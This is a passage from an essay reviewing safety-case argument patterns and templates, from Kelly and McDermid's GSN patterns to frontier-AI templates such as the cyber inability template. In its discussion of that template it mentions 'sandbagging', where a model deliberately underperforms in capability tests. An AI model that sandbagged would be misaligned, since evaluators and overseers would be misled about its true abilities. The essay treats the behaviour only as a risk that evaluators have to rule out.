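Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, used language models to review assurance cases instead of writing them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 960 reviews of four human-written cases, including the one for the infusion pump. DeepSeek-R1 identified that the goal about overinfusion had no support and suggested suitable evidence. But all four models sometimes invented elements of a case or missed duplicate labels that they had been told to list. Their agreement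 about which cases were good ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these results do not show what current models can do.

### How much reuse there is, and whether it helps

In *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), Gleirscher and Kugele surveyed patterns for designing safe systems and for arguing about their safety. They found a lack of research on how patterns improve safety claims. People often describe patterns as "best practice" or "proven in use". Gleirscher and Kugele did not know whether either description was true, but thought the published examples supported such descriptions better for design patterns than for argument patterns. They also found relatively few evaluations or reports of experience,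 and no studies of "antipatterns", which would record bad practice so that others could avoid it.

The standard IEC 61508 requires engineers who call a physical component "proven in use" to show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for its safety function, and they can collect failure records to support this. An argument has no comparable failure rate, because a faulty one can remain in a safety case for years without an accident. Gleirscher and Kugele suggested evaluating where people had used argument patterns and declared them fit for reuse in certification, with a database to register reusable components. This would serve part of the purpose that Kelly and McDermid intended for the Known Uses heading.

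Evidence about everyday reuse is indirect. For *Challenges for Reuse in a Safety-Critical Context* (2014), Martin, Baumgart and colleagues interviewed people at companies in several industries and found that most reuse was still ad hoc. A main challenge was showing that the assumptions behind a reused component still held in the new system, as they failed to do in Ariane 5. The study covered components, not argument patterns. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of pattern reuse, particularly between organisations. They attributed this mainly to how few people publish their experiences, so engineers may use patterns much more than the literature suggests.

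Habli and colleagues thought the evidence for safety cases as a whole was weak too, and listed a lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to improving it. Companies will rarely pay to assure the same system twice. The researchers sketched a study comparing a GSN safety case with two alternatives, a detailed hazard log and the documents that an aviation software standard requires. They would measure how well engineers understood the software's contribution to hazards, then count safety events over five years of operation. They predicted that a clearer argument would make little difference for familiar wheel-braking software but would help with an aircraft that taxis itself. Researchers could study patterns in the same way, by comparing teams that use them to write GSN arguments with teams that don't.

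### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Some critics think that safety cases can do harm, which patterns could reduce or increase. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented it. The actual safety case was "riddled with errors" and essentially a "paperwork" exercise, in words quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025).

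Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore contrary evidence. Habli and colleagues consider this objection credible. Leveson proposed that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe. As Gleirscher and Kugele describe it, engineers would reduce each risk they found and try again until they found no more evidence of danger.

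A pattern could easily strengthen the bias. Its top goal is already that the system is safe, and the goals below it specify what favourable evidence to look for. The ALARP pattern has no place for evidence against a claim. The tiered software patterns are better in this respect because the engineer has to consider what could go wrong at every tier. The Wildcat researchers had to turn a reassuring requirement to keep to a good path into a description of how the software could fail. This is a step towards Leveson's proposal, although they still had to show that the developers had managed the failure acceptably.

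Patterns also make safety cases less work to write, which helps teams that only want a document as much as teams that want to understand their system. Automation may increase the risk that teams produce safety cases without that understanding. Habli and colleagues suggested that safety cases may work partly by making engineers think about their system. If so, a program that fills in the pattern would remove some of the benefit. The avionics team, however, used its patterns to see which activities mattered most for safety. None of these studies measured how often either outcome occurs.

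Hawkins, who had led the work on the software patterns, replied to both criticisms in 2025. He argued that the notations were adequate and that the process needed to change. In his method, each time developers break a claim down, they look for significant reasons why the argument might be wrong. They can answer each challenge by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, or adding an argument for confidence in the disputed point. If the challenge concerns how people will use the system, they can add an argument about its operation or arrange to monitor it. They record the challenges for later readers, and independent reviewers look for any that the developers missed.

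In Hawkins's insulin pump example, the first version of the argument covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers then ask whether the list is complete, and find from experience with earlier pumps that some patients are allergic to the materials. They add allergic reactions as a fourth hazard, with a claim to address it, and arrange for users to report any new hazards.

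Hawkins did not discuss patterns, but asking whether the list is complete would also expose the gap in the ALARP pattern, which covers only identified hazards. He has demonstrated the method only on this simplified pump and left trials on more complex systems and assessment by independent developers to future work.

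## From patterns to templates in other fields

Kelly and McDermid wrote their patterns for industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Authors in newer fields, including artificial intelligence, have since published reusable safety arguments, which many of them call templates. The meanings of "pattern" and "template" overlap, and usage varies.

### Patterns and templates

In the GSN standard, a template is a special kind of pattern. SCSC does not allow a published template to contain undeveloped goals, so the engineer only has to supply data. A table specifies the value for every blank and the outcome of every multiplicity and choice. The finished safety case can then show the template once, beside its table, instead of repeating the argument for every row. This is the only exception to the rule that authors must remove the pattern symbols before they deliver a safety case.

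SCSC's example adapts the top pattern of Hawkins and Kelly's software catalogue to an aircraft. Its table lists three hazards for the brake-control software and two for the fuel-control software. For fuel starvation, it lists three software functions that could contribute: fuel distribution, the pumps and the cut-off valve. SCSC warns that a blank row in such a table may mean either that the system needs nothing there or that the author forgot to fill it in.

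Authors who write about AI usually use "template" to mean something larger. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a template as a blueprint for building a safety case in a particular domain, and a pattern as a reusable fragment of argument that captures "a proven approach" to a specific problem. They don't keep to this distinction, and later describe templates as modules to combine and patterns as "end-to-end" structures.

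Size still helps distinguish a pattern from a template. An engineer who applies Kelly and McDermid's ALARP pattern has to find the argument about each hazard elsewhere. A template for a whole area of risk supplies the reasoning down to the kind of test result the engineer needs. Its author therefore makes more decisions for the engineer and has more chances to be wrong about the system.

### Software that learns

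Kelly and McDermid themselves helped to extend patterns to software whose behaviour nobody can predict from its design. They worked with Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues on flight control for unmanned aircraft, in a project for NASA (*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, 2007). A neural network might learn during a flight to compensate for a damaged wing. Conventional certification could show that engineers had correctly built the program that runs the network, but this would not be a compelling safety argument, because the aircraft's behaviour depends on the rules the network has learned.

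Alexander and colleagues divided the aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. They assumed that adaptive software is valuable mainly because it can keep the aircraft safe in some situations that conventional software cannot handle. They then outlined two alternative top-level arguments.

The first is that the adaptive system is at least as safe as a conventional one. It has to behave like the conventional system, within limits that matter for flight, wherever that system is safe, and it has to cope with some situations where the conventional system is unsafe. Engineers could test the first part "back to back", by comparing the two systems under the same conditions, and the second by simulating damage.

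The second adds two claims to the ALARP argument to justify using adaptive software at all. The engineer has to show that the software provides a safety benefit and that no other technique could provide it.

The comparison with a conventional system differs more from the 1997 pattern. It relies on the software's response to damage never increasing the risk in normal flight. Alexander and colleagues listed this as an assumption, which needs no support in GSN, but noted that perhaps it should be a goal. It probably should be, because software that wrongly detected wing damage could make a healthy aircraft unsafe.

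Later authors wrote patterns for machine learning more generally. Lee and colleagues describe one by Wozniak and colleagues (2020) that covers data quality, training and monitoring in operation, and one by Kaur and colleagues (2020) that adds robustness tests for deep neural networks. These patterns mainly changed the evidence, since training data now matters as much as the design. Porter, Habli, McDermid and Kaas (2024) instead changed the top claim, which in their pattern is that a system respects ethical principles such as fairness and transparency. By then, patterns also covered medical devices, including the infusion pump in Odu and colleagues' experiments.

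### The cyber inability template

The best-developed template for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, concerns cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards, because it lacks the necessary abilities. The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, chose this argument because it is the simplest and because developers already relied on it, often without saying so.

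They drew the template in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation developed at Adelard that they considered simpler than GSN. In CAE, an argument explains how lower claims or evidence support a higher claim, much as a strategy does in GSN. The template mostly uses two kinds of argument, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition divides a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a hard-to-test claim with a similar one that is easier to test, and a "side-claim" states that the two are close enough.

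The argument has five steps:

1. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques that people have already observed, and novel ones, which would use AI for methods that nobody yet knows.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer chooses "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert tries to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of an apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience.
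3. The developer replaces the real attack with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden string. To set the pass mark, evaluators estimate how well non-experts and apprentices would do without the model.
4. Evaluators measure the model's performance on the challenges. The model can work alone, with hints from a person, or as an assistant to people attempting the tasks.
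5. The developer argues that the tests brought out the model's full ability. Evaluators have to try different prompts, tools and further training, and rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly.

The template also marks "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might fail. The original patterns had no symbol for these.

| Part of the argument | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|
| Choice of risk models | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
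| Choice of challenges | Evaluators have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly; combined scores may miss some real-world ability |
| Full ability | Attackers may have better training data than the evaluators; people may keep improved techniques to themselves |
| Novel attacks | Harm may occur before anyone can respond; developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model |

Two of the template's other assumptions are weaker than they look. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that fails at basic attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. This is reasonable for people, who usually learn the basics first, but an AI model can be good at a hard task and bad at an easier one. Goemans and colleagues also treat conventional and novel attacks as the only two possibilities, but by their own definitions, a method that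 researchers have described but nobody has observed in use is neither.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also found that the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The evidence consists of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. All three concern what the developer would do once a new kind of attack appeared, so they cannot show that there is no risk of one. An argument could connect this evidence to a weaker claim, that the developer would respond before serious harm occurred, but one of the template's own defeaters calls that claim into question.

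The central claim does not fit the strongest models of late 2026, whose cybersecurity skills are far above an apprentice's, but a developer could still use the template for a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues expected the argument to have limits and named two alternatives, that safeguards prevent the model from doing harm or that the model reliably behaves well although it could do harm. They also thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which can't safely be assumed of current models.

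Newer work addresses some of this. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues in which the argument rests on safeguards against misuse. The evidence includes models of the threats, deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and the organisation's plans for responding. Lee and colleagues also describe a system that Cârlan and colleagues (2024) designed and demonstrated on a cyber template. It links the claims in a safety case to current measurements of the AI system, so it could alert a developer when a claim of inability is no longer true.

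### Comparing an AI system with what it replaces

Lee and colleagues wanted templates that would cover more than one risk. They reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues responded with a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, and with four patterns:

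- **Discovery-driven evaluation** is for systems whose abilities emerge only in testing. The developer limits how people can use the system, explains and fixes each problem found, and measures the risk that remains.
- **Marginal risk without ground truth** is for tasks with no correct answer to check against. The developer argues that the system is at least as safe as an accepted alternative.
- **Continuous evolution** is for systems that keep changing. The developer argues after each update that the system is still acceptably safe.
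- **Threshold-comparator** is for systems that have to satisfy several numerical limits. The developer explains how the limits combine and which has priority when they conflict.

Each pattern has five headings: the problem, the types of claim, the types of argument, the evidence and an example structure. No heading covers known uses, pitfalls or situations in which an engineer should avoid the pattern.

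Lee and colleagues applied the marginal-risk pattern to a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Normally, two people score each bid independently and then resolve their differences. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them, using the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt. No bid has a single correct score, so the researchers claimed that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. They tested it on 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0 per cent for two people and 2.8 per cent for a person and the AI. They concluded that the AI-based process could be safely adopted.

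The results do not justify such a broad conclusion. A difference of 0.2 percentage points across 200 tenders amounts to less than half a tender. Lee and colleagues defined risk in nine dimensions, including security, fairness and privacy, but gave a figure only for inconsistency. Agreement also does not show good judgement, because the AI and the human reviewer would agree often and choose poor suppliers if both preferred well-written bids to good ones.

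The researchers also changed the test between the pattern and the case study. In the pattern, the test is whether the difference between the two processes is within a set margin. In the case study, they compared the new process's own inconsistency, 2.8 per cent, with a limit of 5 per cent. A result of 4.9 per cent would have passed this test, although it is well above the 3.0 per cent for human reviewers.

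The argument resembles the 2007 comparison between adaptive and conventional flight control, but aviation has established ways to certify conventional control software. For the tenders, the comparison was with a human process that procurement policy accepted but whose scores nobody could check. A claim to be "no worse" offers little reassurance when there is little evidence about the process being replaced.

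### How much descends from the original patterns

Some of this work clearly comes from Kelly and McDermid. Both co-wrote the 2007 report, McDermid co-wrote the ethics pattern, and SCSC's template adapts a York pattern using an extended version of their notation.

The cyber template has a less direct connection. Goemans and colleagues cite Kelly's later work for the definition of a safety case and for GSN, but they do not cite the 1997 paper on patterns. They say their structure draws partly on a 2021 set of templates by Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, made mainly for autonomous vehicles. Those templates use CAE and, according to Lee and colleagues, cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors and sensors that rely on machine learning. The cyber template therefore belongs to the wider tradition of safety cases, and is closer to Adelard's branch of it than to York's patterns.

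Lee and colleagues draw on both branches. They cite the 1997 paper as an early method for reusing arguments across projects, and Kelly's thesis for dividing patterns into top-down, bottom-up and general ones. But they build their own patterns from CAE elements and leave out most of the original documentation.

A similar structure does not prove that one argument pattern came from another. Denney and Pai pointed out in a 2015 NASA report that authors can also derive patterns from safety standards, methods of reasoning and software tools. Two groups that start from the same standard might well produce the same argument without reading each other's work. Citations can also mislead, since people pick up ideas from colleagues and forget where they came from. The documents do show that AI authors inherited the idea of a reusable argument more fully than the practice of recording when to use it.

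### Templates without a track record

Kelly and McDermid's 1998 paper, *Safety Case Patterns – Reusing Successful Arguments*, began with approaches they had seen engineers use repeatedly. Even then, there was little published evidence of success, as the ALARP pattern listed one known use. The cyber template has less evidence behind it, because Goemans and colleagues wrote it for a hypothetical model. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, but this does not show that either company has used a published template to decide on a release.

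The change from recording arguments to proposing them came before frontier AI. Alexander and colleagues surveyed the literature on adaptive systems in 2007 and found very few results on safety and no substantial work on certifying agent-based software for flight, so they had hardly any successful arguments to record. They presented their outlines as building blocks for a future catalogue and left the GSN patterns to the next phase of the project.

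Writers on AI often justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this reasoning works only if AI safety cases also adopt the methods of those industries, and they think many of those methods have been left out. Aerospace engineers defend an aircraft engine by explaining the decisions they made throughout its development, including the tests they ran. AI safety cases mostly rely on tests of a finished model.

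Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that their template covers only the decision to release a model. They did not think anyone could yet write a complete safety case for a frontier model, and they doubted that existing methods would transfer well. Feakins and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer. On either view, an AI template needs a track record of its own and cannot rely on the nuclear industry's.

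There is still a good case for publishing templates. Developers were already using test results to imply that their models were safe, and Goemans and colleagues wanted to write out the reasoning so that people could see exactly where they disagreed. This worked for the claim about novel attacks, where Feakins and colleagues could identify the faulty step by its label, C2.2. They also used earlier AI sketches as material for their own case study. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) also offered an inability argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI* purely as an illustration, and said they did not claim that it would be sufficient or sound.

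A template can serve as a draft for criticism without a track record, but it needs one before developers rely on it to approve a release. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal by other AI researchers to turn safety arguments into hard standards, because safety cases should change with the system and its context. A fixed version of the cyber template would have kept developers testing for apprentice-level skills after their models had exceeded that level.

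Goemans and colleagues also noted that their template treats every claim as either true or false, and suggested giving each one a probability. If an argument needs ten independent claims, for example, and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. To estimate such probabilities well, reviewers would need a record of which claims in earlier safety cases turned out to be wrong.
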